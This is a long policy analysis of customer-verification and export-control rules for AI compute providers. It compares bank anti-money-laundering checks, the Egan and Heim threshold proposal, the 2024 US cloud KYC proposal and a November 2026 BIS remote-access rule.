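Five years is a long time between updates when the product is computing power. At the 5% and 20% rates assumed in the earlier calculation, 17.7% of the original customers would be barred and undetected just before the first update if updates were five-yearly, compared with 3.9% if they were yearly. A government that applied the European rule to compute would have to put nearly all large customers in the higher-risk group for the deadlines to matter.

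European banks also have to check official registers of beneficial owners and report any discrepancies with what they know, which goes further than the US rule. But companies supply much of the information in those registers, so a bank may be comparing two statements from the same company.

### What TD Bank stopped watching

The bank model depends on monitoring, and TD Bank, then the tenth-largest bank in the United States, left most of its transactions unmonitored for years. In October 2024 it pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate US anti-money-laundering law and to launder money. According to the Justice Department, the bank's automated monitoring omitted 92% of its transaction volume between January 2018 and April 2024. The unmonitored transactions were worth about $18.3 trillion and included most cheques and all domestic electronic transfers between bank accounts.

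Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank's accounts between 2019 and 2023. One man accounted for about $470 million, much of it cash that he deposited at branches into accounts in other people's names. He gave employees gift cards worth more than $57,000. The bank had to report his large cash deposits, but it failed to name him as the depositor in more than 500 of those reports. The bank had identified the account holders but left out the person using their accounts, which resembles the case of the customer whose statement is true but whose chips someone else uses.

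Employees had noticed the cash, so the bank could have found him without a new trigger. Internal auditors and regulators had also raised concerns about the bank's monitoring over several years. Management kept compliance spending roughly flat while the business grew. The US authorities eventually imposed about $3 billion in penalties, appointed outside monitors and capped the assets of TD's US banks.

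The case counts against the model because the gap lasted more than six years even though examiners were in place throughout. But the authorities could later establish what the bank had failed to monitor, and the penalty was large enough for other banks to notice. A compute provider with no examiners could presumably go longer without monitoring. It could also have a complete set of customer forms during that time, since TD's failure was mostly in what happened after accounts were opened.

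### How much do bank controls catch?

FinCEN considered the benefits of its 2016 rule impossible to quantify, so it calculated a break-even point instead. The rule would cost between $148 million and $287 million a year, and the Treasury put the proceeds of financial crime in the United States at $300 billion a year. FinCEN concluded that the rule would be worth its cost if it reduced illicit activity by 0.6%. The Treasury believed the reduction would be larger, but a break-even calculation only shows how large a reduction the rule needs and is not evidence that the rule achieves it.

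Authorities recover only a small share of criminal money, according to the available estimates. In *Estimating Illicit Financial Flows Resulting from Drug Trafficking and Other Transnational Organized Crimes* (2011), the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that criminals laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009 and that authorities seized or froze less than 1% of it, probably about 0.2%. In *Does Crime Still Pay?* (2016), Europol, the EU's police agency, found that European authorities froze about 2.2% of estimated criminal proceeds between 2010 and 2014 and finally confiscated 1.1%.

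Ronald Pol (2020) was harsher in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* He estimated that the policy affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances and costs businesses more than a hundred times what governments recover from criminals.

These percentages look more precise than they are. Nobody observes the total amount of criminal money, so the denominator is a guess, and Europol's and the UN's results differ more than fivefold. The numerator includes property that police found without a bank's help. It excludes criminals who never tried to open an account and those who went to prison because of a bank record but had no money left to seize.

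*Getting to Effectiveness* (2018), a survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large US banks, found that law enforcement followed up with the median bank on about 4% of its suspicious activity reports. The share of reports that investigators use is probably higher, because they can use FinCEN's database without calling the bank, and because banks have an interest in showing that the reports are wasteful.

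On this evidence, bank controls take only a small share of criminal money, and how much they deter is an open question. None of the estimates separates the effect of the ownership certificate from that of monitoring, reports and police work, so they can't show whether a signed statement achieves much on its own. Field experiments that try to open accounts or form companies without proper identification test that part of the controls more directly.

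Low seizure rates in banking also do not predict results for compute. A bank that detects a transfer after the money has left has often lost it, but a compute provider that discovers a barred customer in month 12 of a two-year contract can still withhold half of the chip-hours.

### What carries over to compute

Like a bank, a compute provider can easily use a signed certificate, keep it for five years and reopen the customer's file after a relevant event. It can also exempt small rentals, as FinCEN exempts products that are hard to misuse, such as store credit cards with a limit of $50,000. But it has to change the banks' form to ask for the customer's ultimate parent as well as natural persons.

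The reliance clause lets a bank trust its customer unless it knows of a reason not to, but the bank must also monitor the account, which makes it harder to stay ignorant. If a compute rule included the clause without the monitoring, the provider that checked the least would have the best excuse for missing a problem. BIS's ban on "self-blinding" only partly addresses this, because it does not require companies to collect information.

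Compute providers have no close equivalent to payment monitoring. A payment has a sender, a recipient and an amount, and often another bank at the other end has checked its own customer. A chip-hour has no recipient, so the provider has to infer who benefits from the work by looking at bills, logins and patterns of use.

Compute providers also have nowhere comparable to send a suspicion. They can contact BIS, but the United States has no collection of millions of compute reports that would let an official match one provider's suspicions with another's. Banks can also share some suspicions directly with each other, and Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act protects them from liability if they notify FinCEN and follow its conditions. Egan and Heim worry that antitrust law might stop compute providers from doing the same, and no similar protection exists for them yet. Compute providers also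 have not had examiners visit on a schedule and read a sample of their files.

Compute providers have more time and money to check a large customer's statements than banks have for a typical account. FinCEN let banks accept the customer's word partly because they open huge numbers of accounts and customers expect to get one quickly. An order for 1,000 H100s takes weeks to negotiate and is worth about $17.5 million a year at the price assumed earlier. Spending $5,000 a year on shareholder records and an investigator's time would use less than 0.03% of that revenue.

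## What have researchers and the US government proposed for cloud providers?

In 2023, Egan and Heim proposed full checks only for the few customers who buy enough computing power to train a leading AI model, because a thorough check costs little compared with a $35 million compute contract but a lot compared with a $20 one. In January 2024, the Commerce Department instead proposed a lighter identity check for every foreign customer of a US cloud provider, however small.

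### A threshold in computing operations

Under Egan and Heim's scheme, a provider's duties begin when a customer's total computing passes a threshold, measured in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. The provider can calculate the total from its bills without looking at the customer's data. Egan and Heim suggested an initial threshold equal to the computing used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, two leading models of 2023. Only a handful of models had reached that level.

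If the threshold were 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a common outside estimate for GPT-4's training, the invented Singapore company's contract would cross it. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed, and training software might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, 1,000 chips would perform about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations over two years. The provider can do this calculation before anyone signs.

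For customers who buy a little at a time, Egan and Heim propose warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. If the Singapore company bought its computing month by month, the warnings would come after about nine and a half months and 15 months. The provider would cut off access at the threshold if it had not finished its checks. Egan and Heim expect few customers to be near the threshold, because most use far less computing than a frontier developer. But they worry about "structuring", in which a customer splits a large project into pieces that each stay below the threshold. Bank customers did this with cash once banks had to report transactions above $10,000.

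The threshold would also need regular review. Egan and Heim expected the computing used for training to keep doubling every six to 12 months. At that pace, the largest training runs would use eight to 64 times as much after three years, and a threshold fixed at the 2023 level would catch many ordinary developers. But better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, since a dangerous model might then need less computing.

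### Reviews, reports and enforcement

Above the threshold, the provider would identify the customer's directors, senior managers and beneficial owners, including their aliases and government identification numbers. It would also collect the company's articles of association, a general description of the project and, where relevant, details of anyone subletting the chips.

Egan and Heim list three kinds of event that should make the provider look again:

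- a contract change that takes the customer over the threshold;
- purchases larger than the stated project should need;
- use that doesn't fit the stated purpose, such as signs of training by a customer who said it would only run finished models.

All three concern how much computing the customer uses or what the customer does with it. The sale of the Singapore company in month eight is not among them, so the provider would have no obvious reason to review the customer again if the new owner kept using the chips as before. The provider might still notice if the buyer's engineers logged in from Shenzhen, because Egan and Heim count internet addresses in a "country of concern" as a possible sign of high risk.

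The government would define high-risk profiles, and providers would report customers who matched them. A provider could still serve a customer it had reported. Possible signs of high risk include unclear funding, directors affiliated with research institutions in a country of concern, and a request for far more computing power than leading models need. Egan and Heim wanted to require licences only for customers who were above the threshold and on the Entity List. They wanted the government to learn how other Chinese customers used American computing power before restricting that use further.

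A new unit in the Commerce Department would set the threshold with industry, enforce the scheme and order providers to suspend customers who broke the rules. Egan and Heim also suggest rewards for whistleblowers and substantial fines for deliberate violations. They point to US banking, where regulators did not enforce reporting duties between 1972 and 1985 and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985.

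### Why cover so few customers?

Egan and Heim wanted to spare cloud companies a burden like that of US financial institutions, which spent an estimated $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022. They give an estimate of $50 million for training GPT-4, and a developer with that much to spend can afford the cost of some paperwork. The largest clouds also have the staff to process it. A scheme covering every AI model would burden many harmless companies and give the government more information than it could use.

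Egan and Heim accept that their proposal would miss some dangerous work, such as specialised models that raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons but need little computing power. They leave those models to other safeguards.

This is a good argument if the government wants to find the companies training the largest models. It doesn't apply well to the hackers who prompted Trump's 2021 order, since a hacker may need only one rented server. Egan and Heim suggested serving both aims with a light check on all customers under the 2021 order and full checks on those above the threshold.

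### Who the 2024 proposal would cover

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) contains the proposed rule and a preamble explaining it. The rule would require any US company that rents out computing infrastructure, including resellers, to check its customers' identities. It has no computing threshold for these checks and no exemption for small firms. The department read "infrastructure" broadly enough to include content delivery networks, which keep copies of websites close to their visitors.

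The proposal would not count foreign subsidiaries of US providers as US providers. The invented Singapore company rents chips in Japan. If a Japanese company owns those chips and rents them out, the proposal doesn't apply. It also may not apply if an American cloud provider signs the contract through a Japanese subsidiary, unless the subsidiary is reselling its parent's service. To see how the proposal works, suppose the Singapore company rents directly from a US cloud provider.

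AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, reproduces the regulatory text in *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. The rule would require providers to collect most of the information listed in the 2021 order, including payment details and a log of internet addresses. The department dropped national identification numbers, which it considered too burdensome to verify. It added the customer's place of incorporation, where the customer will use the service, and the customer's beneficial owners, defined as individuals who hold at least 25% of the customer or exercise "substantial control" over it.

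Providers would not have to ask who the customer's ultimate parent is or, for most customers, what the computing is for. Unlike a company that certifies its owners to a bank, the customer would not have to sign its answers. A provider could ask for a signature on its own form, but the proposal relies on the provider's checks.

### Claims to be American

The proposal exempts an account only if the customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons. A foreign hacker could try to avoid the rules by claiming to be American, but the provider must use "reasonable due diligence" to establish the true identity of anyone who makes that claim. Another clause, in the text AGORA reproduces, refers to verifying US-person status with the same methods the provider uses for foreign customers.

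The preamble is more lenient, stating that providers would not have to verify the identity of customers whose accounts a US person opened, unless a foreign owner joined or someone resold the service to a foreigner. Together, the two passages rule out relying on a ticked box but don't specify how much more a provider needs. One provider might ask for a passport, while another might argue that a US billing address and bank card are enough. The U.S. Department of Commerce asked the public whether the information it planned to collect would let providers tell foreign customers from American ones.

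"US person" also covers more than US citizens and residents. It includes anyone located in the United States and any company organised under US law, even one wholly owned by a Shenzhen firm. The rule applies to such a company only if it has a foreign individual as a beneficial owner. If nobody owns 25% of the Shenzhen firm, whether the subsidiary has a foreign beneficial owner depends on who exercises "substantial control", a term the proposal doesn't define. A subsidiary that named only its American manager as a beneficial owner might escape the rule.

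### What counts as verification?

The provider would have to verify foreign customers and their beneficial owners before opening an account. It could use documents, other methods or both, as long as its written programme described the methods and explained how it judged whether documents were valid. If it still doubted a company's identity, it would have to find out more about the people behind the account, including those authorised to sign for it.

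The checks must let the provider form a "reasonable belief" that it knows the customer's true identity. As with banks, the checks mainly verify identity, and no clause explicitly requires the provider to search for an owner the customer left out.

A provider that can't verify a customer has some discretion. Its programme must specify when it will refuse an account, when it will close one, and when the customer may use one with restricted permissions or closer monitoring while checks continue. If the checks fail, the provider may monitor the account more closely instead of closing it. The annual certification must include the number of unverified foreign accounts and the date the provider will shut each one off if the customer remains unverified. Temporary access is riskier when the customer uses 1,000 AI chips than when it runs a small website.

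The table shows how far the provider can rely on the customer's word.

| Fact | What the provider must do | Can it rely on the customer's word? |
|---|---|---|
| The customer is a US person | Use reasonable due diligence | No, but the proposal specifies no minimum evidence |
| A named foreign owner is who he claims to be | Verify his identity | No |
| The customer has named all its owners | Ask for the names | Largely, unless something raises doubts |
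| No new owner has joined | Require the customer to report new owners, and recheck its information periodically | Until the next recheck |
| A foreign reseller knows its own customers | Require the reseller to run an identification programme | The provider relies mostly on the reseller |

### Resellers

A US provider could sell to a foreign reseller only if the reseller ran its own identification programme. The provider would have to give the department a copy of that programme within ten days of a request. If the provider learned that a reseller had no working programme, it would have to take steps to close the reseller's account, and it would have to end the relationship within 30 days if it knew that the reseller had not fixed the problem.

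The US provider would collect the reseller's procedures and some statistics, but most customer files would stay with the reseller abroad. An investigator looking for the person behind an attack might therefore still need the foreign reseller's help. Providers would have to keep their own records for two years after an account closed or the customer last used it, compared with five years for a bank.

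### What providers would update every year

The annual update concerns the provider's written programme. Each year the provider would certify that it had reviewed the programme, revised it for new services and threats, counted the customers it could not verify, and recorded how it resolved each case. It could truthfully certify this without asking the Singapore company whether its owners had changed.

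A separate clause on customer records requires the provider to have "risk-based procedures" for making customers report new beneficial owners and for "periodic continued verification" of the information they have given. The clause sets no fixed interval for verification, so a provider could recheck its largest customers every month and its smallest every five years if it could justify the difference by their risk.

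This goes further than triggered updating, but whether the provider would learn that the company was sold in month eight depends on when it schedules its checks. A check in month 12 might reveal the sale, while one in month 36 would come a year after the contract ended.

The drafting is inconsistent about whether foreign resellers' programmes must include the periodic checks. One provision in AGORA's copy requires them, but two others omit that clause from the list of requirements. A final rule would need to settle this, since the US provider knows least about a reseller's customers.

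The department could inspect programmes, assess providers' compliance and request audits. The maximum civil penalty would be $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. On a $35 million contract, the penalty could reach $70 million. Wilful violations could lead to up to 20 years in prison.

Providers could also apply for an exemption from the identification rules if they ran an approved programme to detect and respond to abuse. This may be sensible when the aim is to catch hackers, whose attacks leave traces, but it would work poorly for export controls, since a restricted company can use a provider's chips without doing anything that looks like abuse.

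### Reports of large training runs

The proposal's AI provisions came from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. If a provider knew of a transaction that could let a foreign person train a large model capable of aiding cyberattacks, it would have to file a report within 15 days. The report would identify the customer and its owners, estimate the number of operations in the training run, give the run's expected dates, and describe how the developer protected the finished model from theft.

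Under the proposal, "knowledge" included awareness of a high probability, which the department could infer if a provider deliberately avoided the facts. A transaction could also become reportable after training began, for instance if changes to the training made the model more capable than planned. The proposal therefore included a triggered update for the model being trained and set a deadline for it, but set no deadline for rechecking a customer's owners.

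The department left the technical threshold to later rules. Executive Order 14110 had set an interim threshold of 10²⁶ operations, on a cluster able to perform 10²⁰ operations a second. The hypothetical customer's 1,000 chips have about 1% of that speed. Even at full speed for two years, they would perform about 6.3 × 10²⁵ operations, so the customer would not be reportable under the interim threshold.

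### Objections and costs

The U.S. Department of Commerce asked for public comments in September 2021, before it drafted the rule, and received 21. Most commenters who discussed cost expected it to be substantial. The department responded by letting each provider design a programme to suit its size, products and risks.

Commenters said the rule could conflict with European and Californian data-protection law. The department replied that the information it wanted was either unprotected or covered by exemptions. It also proposed to limit which employees and outsiders could see the records. Some commenters wanted a narrow definition of infrastructure that would exclude companies selling finished software, while others wanted the rule to catch as much malicious activity as possible. The department chose what it called an "expansive" definition but left out foreign subsidiaries.

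Some commenters warned that US companies would lose foreign business because of the "special measures", the account restrictions in the 2021 order. The proposal would require the Secretary of Commerce to consider the competitive harm to US providers before imposing any of these measures. Egan and Heim had a similar worry about their own scheme and wanted other countries to adopt matching rules.

Others argued that skilled hackers would evade identity checks. In its summary of the comments, the department did not directly answer this objection, which is probably the most serious one for any rule that relies on information customers provide about themselves.

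The department estimated the annual cost to industry at between $270,672 and $171.7 million. The low estimate is based on 20 companies each opening 100 relevant accounts a year, and the high estimate on 1,837 companies each opening 1,000. The higher company count includes every telecommunications reseller in the country, most of which probably don't sell cloud services.

Both figures assume that checking each new account takes about 20 minutes and costs $39. That might cover an identity document and a search of government lists, but not a chain of holding companies in three countries. The estimate also leaves out the cost of checking existing customers, although the rule covers them, according to the preamble. 1,000 new accounts a year also seems low for the four large providers that the department says dominate the market. If one of them opened a million new foreign accounts a year, it alone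 would spend $39 million on checks. In both estimates, revising the written programmes costs more than checking new customers.

In *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, the lawyers Slack, Duffy and colleagues called the proposed requirements "comprehensive and potentially burdensome" and compared them to financial regulation. The 2024 text then had its own round of public comment, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a business lobby, filed 12 pages on the closing day. US agencies normally answer such comments when they issue a final rule.

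### Is the proposal still alive?

AGORA lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy collected in March 2025, about two months after Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. As of the end of 2026, it is unclear whether the department has finalised the rule, withdrawn it or left it pending. Providers have no duties under a proposed rule until an agency issues a final one.

Revoking Executive Order 14110 did not automatically cancel the proposal, because its identity checks and special measures rested on the 2021 order. The training reports and the specific duty to make foreign resellers verify their customers came from the revoked order. Some of the reseller rules might survive without it, because the 2021 order covers people who sublet computing and allows restrictions on reseller accounts. The training reports would be harder to justify, since the 2021 order never mentions AI.

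Both orders relied on a national emergency over cyberattacks that President Obama declared in 2015, according to the White House's *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2023), released when Biden issued his order. Such an emergency lapses unless the president renews it each year. After revoking Biden's order, Trump renewed the emergency in March 2025, as recorded in the Office of the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2025).

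The department could still finalize the identity-check requirements while the emergency and the 2021 order remain in force. Unless the department expanded them, the checks would not cover the customer's ultimate parent, which the export rule of November 2026 makes decisive.

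## What does the US remote-access rule of November 2026 require?

The November 2026 rule places its first duty on companies that sell AI chips, not on those that rent them out. A seller needs a US licence to ship advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, a large amount of computing power to restricted companies. If the seller claims not to know this, BIS expects it to have asked how the data centre checks its customers. The data centre has a separate duty if one of its customers later becomes a restricted company, as in the invented example.

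The rule's title is *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, and Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026) gives its Federal Register number as 2026-23529. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which binds companies immediately. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so BIS may still change parts of it. In its announcement, BIS credited the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

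### The 12 million threshold

Section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations, the main US rules on exporting sensitive goods, sets the licence requirement. As National Law Review (2026) quotes it, the section covers chips going to a data centre that "is providing or will provide access to more than 12,000,000" units of total processing performance (TPP) to or for restricted companies. BIS allows no licence exceptions and decides applications case by case.

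A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 15,832. A total of 758 H100s, or 223 of the newer B300s, would cross the threshold. The invented customer's 1,000 H100s have a combined TPP of 15.8 million. The 5,080 B300s that Datasection agreed to buy would have a combined TPP of about 274 million, almost 23 times the threshold.

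The threshold measures computing speed, not total computation, so a restricted company crosses it by renting 1,000 H100s for a weekend but not by renting 750 for years. At the rate assumed earlier, 750 H100s would perform about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations in two years, close to the common estimate of the computation used to train GPT-4. Egan and Heim's proposed threshold counts total operations, so the weekend customer would stay below it and the other would cross it early in its third year.

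A provider can't avoid the threshold by spreading one customer's chips over several buildings, because the rule adds up the chips in "linked data centers". According to Katten, these include digitally connected sites that share resources, balance workloads or replicate data as a unified whole. But a restricted company that rented 750 H100s from each of two unconnected providers would apparently stay below the threshold at both. Neither provider would normally know about the other's contract.

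Law firms differ in how they describe the total computing power a provider must count. Suppose a data centre rents 400 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese companies, giving each 6.3 million TPP and the two together 12.7 million. Morrison Foerster describes computing power for "companies", which suggests that the provider must add the two amounts. Katten describes it as power for one restricted company. A cautious provider would add them, but it would then also have to know which of its smaller customers are restricted.

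### Whose computing power counts

A restricted company has its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or one of the 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. Hong Kong counts as part of China under the rule (A&O Shearman, *BIS Interim Final Rule*, 2026).

The words "to or for" extend the licence requirement beyond the company that signs the contract. Another National Law Review article says they cover access through an intermediary. So the requirement would apply to the 800 H100s that the Singapore company sublet to Shenzhen in the earlier example.

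The rule exempts computing that a restricted company uses exclusively for a commercial recommender system, such as software that suggests products in an online shop. The exemption requires a notice to BIS and, according to Legal 500, doesn't cover systems that incorporate generative models. A Chinese retailer could therefore rent 1,000 H100s in Japan to recommend shoes to its customers, but not to train a chatbot. As with other declared uses, the provider may have only the retailer's statement as evidence of how the chips are used.

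### Note 3 and the seller's questions

The licence requirement applies only if the seller has "knowledge" of the restricted use. As in the 2024 cloud proposal, knowledge includes awareness that the use is highly probable, and wilfully avoiding the facts is no defence. BIS can also tell a company directly that a particular shipment is risky enough to need a licence.

Note 3 to section 744.24(a)(1) explains how a seller can show that it lacked knowledge. In the text quoted by National Law Review, the seller "will be expected to obtain and be able to provide sufficient information" about its data-centre customer's know-your-customer checks. Those checks must cover whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of the data centre's customers. The seller has to be ready to show BIS what it learned.

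Under Note 3, if the data centre won't or can't give enough information, this is a red flag that "presumptively provides you with 'knowledge'". The seller can still proceed without a licence if it resolves the red flag first.

For example, a server maker receives an order for 2,000 H100s from a Japanese data centre and asks how the data centre checks its customers. The data centre replies that its customer list is confidential. The server maker is then presumed to know of a restricted use, even though it has no evidence of one. It can press for an answer, apply for a licence or turn down the order. A provider like Datasection, which doesn't publicly name its end customer, would need to tell its suppliers more than it tells the public.

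This presumption is the strongest part of the rule, because a seller can't benefit from a customer's failure to answer. It is less effective against false answers. If the data centre had answered that it checks every customer and has found no Chinese owners, the presumption wouldn't arise, even if the answer was false. The server maker would still have to act on any other warning signs it had seen.

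### Is a signed statement enough?

The quoted parts of Note 3 don't mention signed statements or list any documents that a data centre must collect. Whether a customer's signed statement is enough to prove ownership therefore depends on how BIS interprets "sufficient information".

The wording of Note 3 counts against relying on a letter in which the data centre simply states that none of its customers has Chinese owners. The note refers to information about checks, and to information "sufficient to verify compliance", but such a letter gives only a conclusion and verifies very little. A careful seller would want to know at least what the data centre asks its customers, whom it asks, and what it does when an answer looks wrong.

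It is less clear whether BIS would accept checks that consist of signed statements. Suppose the Japanese data centre has a signed ownership declaration from each of its 40 customers and sends the server maker copies of them all. It has described its checks honestly and completely, but BIS could still say that collecting signatures isn't checking. FinCEN's rule expressly lets banks rely on a customer's certificate unless they know of a reason to doubt it, but the quoted passages of Note 3 give chip sellers no such protection.

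A cautious seller would probably ask for some evidence from outside the customer, such as shareholder records for any customer renting several hundred chips. Only a few customers of a typical data centre would be that large, so the cost would be small compared with the price of the chips. Until BIS publishes guidance or brings a case, though, two sellers could reasonably set very different standards.

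The quoted passages also set no date for updating the information. The seller's knowledge matters at the time of the export, so the seller would naturally ask just before each shipment. A data centre that expands every few months would have to answer often, perhaps more often than under a yearly form. If a data centre buys all its chips at once, the seller might never ask again, even if the data centre rents them out for five years.

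Another part of the rule does require reports at fixed intervals. It adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who uses them. Recipients with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if monthly reports name the parties, their ultimate parents and any additional end users. These reports cover each month's chip shipments, so they wouldn't show that a company renting the chips had changed owners.

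### Headquarters and ownership are separate tests

The data centre's checks must cover more customers than the licence requirement does. A company counts toward the 12 million only if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in a restricted country. The checks must look for "any direct or indirect ownership or control" from such a country, according to the wording quoted in Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). The checks would therefore have to identify a 5% Chinese shareholder, though that shareholding would not by itself make the company count toward the 12 million.

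Some summaries merge the two. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the licence requirement itself as covering companies that people in restricted countries own or control, which is wider than the rule's wording as National Law Review quotes it. A provider that followed the Jones Day version would turn away some customers it could lawfully serve without a licence, or seek licences for them.

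The table applies both tests to customers that each rent 1,000 H100s.

| Customer | Does it count toward the licence threshold? | Should the ownership check find a link? |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore company wholly owned by a group in Shenzhen | Yes | Yes |
| Singapore company in which a Shanghai fund holds 10% | Not because of that stake | Yes |
| Singapore company owned by a woman who lives in Beijing | Probably not, if its real headquarters is in Singapore | Yes |
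| Malaysian company whose Hong Kong lender appoints most of the board | Unclear | Yes |
| Singapore company with no Chinese owners that sublets all its chips to a Shenzhen company | Yes | No |

National Law Review reports that, according to the rule's preamble, BIS made the ownership question broad to stop companies from avoiding the control "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". If a Shenzhen group cut its stake in the Singapore company from 100% to 40% and moved the official headquarters, the provider would still have the 40% stake on file and could ask who actually ran the business.

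The Shanghai fund's 10% stake doesn't trigger a licence, and the quoted passages don't make it a red flag by itself. A provider might reasonably accept the customer after asking whether the fund has any special rights, such as a veto over the budget. Recording the stake and checking it again later would also be sensible, because a minority shareholder is an obvious candidate to buy the whole company.

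The last row repeats the subletting case. The chips count for the licence, but a provider that asked only the ownership question in Note 3 would miss this customer.

### What changes in month eight

In this example, the Japanese provider owns and runs the data centre, and it bought its H100s from a server maker after the rule took effect. The server maker asked about the provider's customer checks, received a good answer and shipped the chips without a licence. It also sent the provider the notice that section 744.24(e) requires. According to Jones Day, this notice states that anyone who ever uses or transfers the chips to give restricted companies more than 12 million TPP must obtain a licence.

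When the Singapore company signs its contract for 15.8 million TPP, it isn't a restricted company, so the contract doesn't trigger the licence requirement. In month eight the Chinese group buys it. Its ultimate parent is now in China, so the provider needs authorisation from BIS to continue supplying the 15.8 million TPP.

BIS can regulate chips that never move because US export law treats a change of end use or end user within a foreign country as a "transfer (in-country)". According to National Law Review, the owner, the operator or another party making the transfer must obtain the authorisation. If different companies own the chips, run the building and sign the rental contract, they would be wise to agree in advance which of them will obtain it.

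The server maker doesn't have to notice the sale. Whether it needed a licence depended on what it knew when it shipped the chips, and the quoted passages don't require it to ask again about chips it has already delivered. It would ask again if the provider ordered more.

The provider therefore has to notice a change of use itself. The server maker's notice is little help because it only covers what to do after a change, not how to tell when one has happened.

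A provider that had no idea it was serving a restricted company would probably not be in breach, because section 744.24 depends on knowledge. This makes the rule workable, since no company can report what it has no way of finding out, but it also lets a provider serve a restricted company lawfully for as long as it has no reason for suspicion. The ban on wilful avoidance limits this. If a compliance officer read about the acquisition in the newspaper and decided not to ask, BIS could argue that she was aware of a high probability that the provider was serving a restricted company. That argument would be much weaker if nobody at the provider followed news about its customers.

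This part of the rule thus works much like triggered updating for the provider. The provider has to act when it learns of a change, but the quoted passages set no schedule for checking. The number of restricted customers who stay in its files therefore depends mostly on *q*, the detection share in the earlier calculation.

If the provider learns of the sale in month 12, it can apply for a licence and suspend the account while it waits. It may also be able to reduce the customer's allocation to 757 H100s, which have 11.98 million TPP, just under the threshold. That would take away 243 chips and leave the Chinese group with about three quarters of its computing power. The allowance would be smaller if the provider had other restricted customers and had to count them together.

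A 2023 control, section 744.23(a)(3), might prevent this. BIS now reads it as covering data centres whose main users are restricted companies, which National Law Review describes as a 50% test. The test wouldn't matter if the Singapore company were one of many customers in a large data centre. But if the provider had built a small data centre just for this company, reducing its allocation to 757 chips wouldn't avoid the control, because the company would still be the main user.

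### The 90-day transition

Data centres that were already providing more than 12 million TPP to restricted companies when BIS published the rule have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. According to the law firms' summaries, they must have the licence by that date, not just have applied for it. BIS will decide applications case by case and could receive a large number at once.

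The Japanese provider couldn't use these 90 days for a sale in month eight, because the Singapore company wasn't a restricted company when the rule came out. The provider would have to stop or get a licence as soon as it knew.

The transition is also the only time when every foreign provider has a reason to review its existing customers. A provider can't tell whether it needs a licence by February without finding out which customers have a parent in a restricted country. Katten lists this review among the most immediate priorities. The review gives providers better customer files to start from, but those files will go out of date.

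The US could restrict future exports to foreign operators that don't obtain a licence in time, according to The Vanguard USA. That would be a serious penalty for a data centre that plans to buy the next generation of Nvidia chips, but less so for one that already has all the chips it wants. The Commerce Department also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that it could respond with import restrictions or by adding companies to the Entity List.

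### How the rule differs from earlier ones

In January 2025, the Biden administration published a much broader scheme, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required licences for advanced chips worldwide, sorted countries into tiers and added a control on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A customer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 advanced chips, without a licence. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the scheme, and the November 2026 rule formally rescinds it. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rescission also ends a programme for approving trusted data centres in advance.

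On 13 May 2025, BIS issued guidance that came closer to the present rule, warning that a seller might need a licence to supply chips to foreign providers that use them to train AI models for companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. Mondaq's *BIS Lays Groundwork For More 'High Probability'‑Based Enforcement* (2025) explains that this warning rested on older controls against weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence. BIS had to connect the training to one of those uses. Section 744.24 has no such condition, so it covers a Chinese company that trains a translation model.

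The 2025 guidance also gave sellers new red flags and directed their attention to data centres above 10 megawatts. That is enough power for about 7,000 H100s, if each needs about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the servers and cooling. The new threshold is 758 H100s, so a seller that had looked closely only at data centres above 10 megawatts would now have to look at many more.

The Affiliates Rule, which BIS published in the Federal Register in September 2025, dealt with ownership differently. It extended BIS's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed companies. Under the rule's Red Flag 29, an exporter that knows a customer has a listed owner, but not how much that owner holds, must find out.

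The suspension of the Affiliates Rule was due to end ten days before the remote-access rule took effect. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), prolongs it until 10 January 2027, and BIS could extend it again. Even when in force, the Affiliates Rule might not affect the Singapore company. If the Chinese buyer isn't on a list and has no listed owners, neither that rule nor Red Flag 29 applies, but section 744.24 does because of where the buyer is headquartered.

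BIS had also made customer checks a condition of selling chips to China itself. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that it would refuse licences for certain chips with a case-by-case review. The change covers Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100, and chips that are equivalent or less advanced. One condition is that the recipient uses "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to prevent unauthorised remote use of the chips (Federal Register, 2026).

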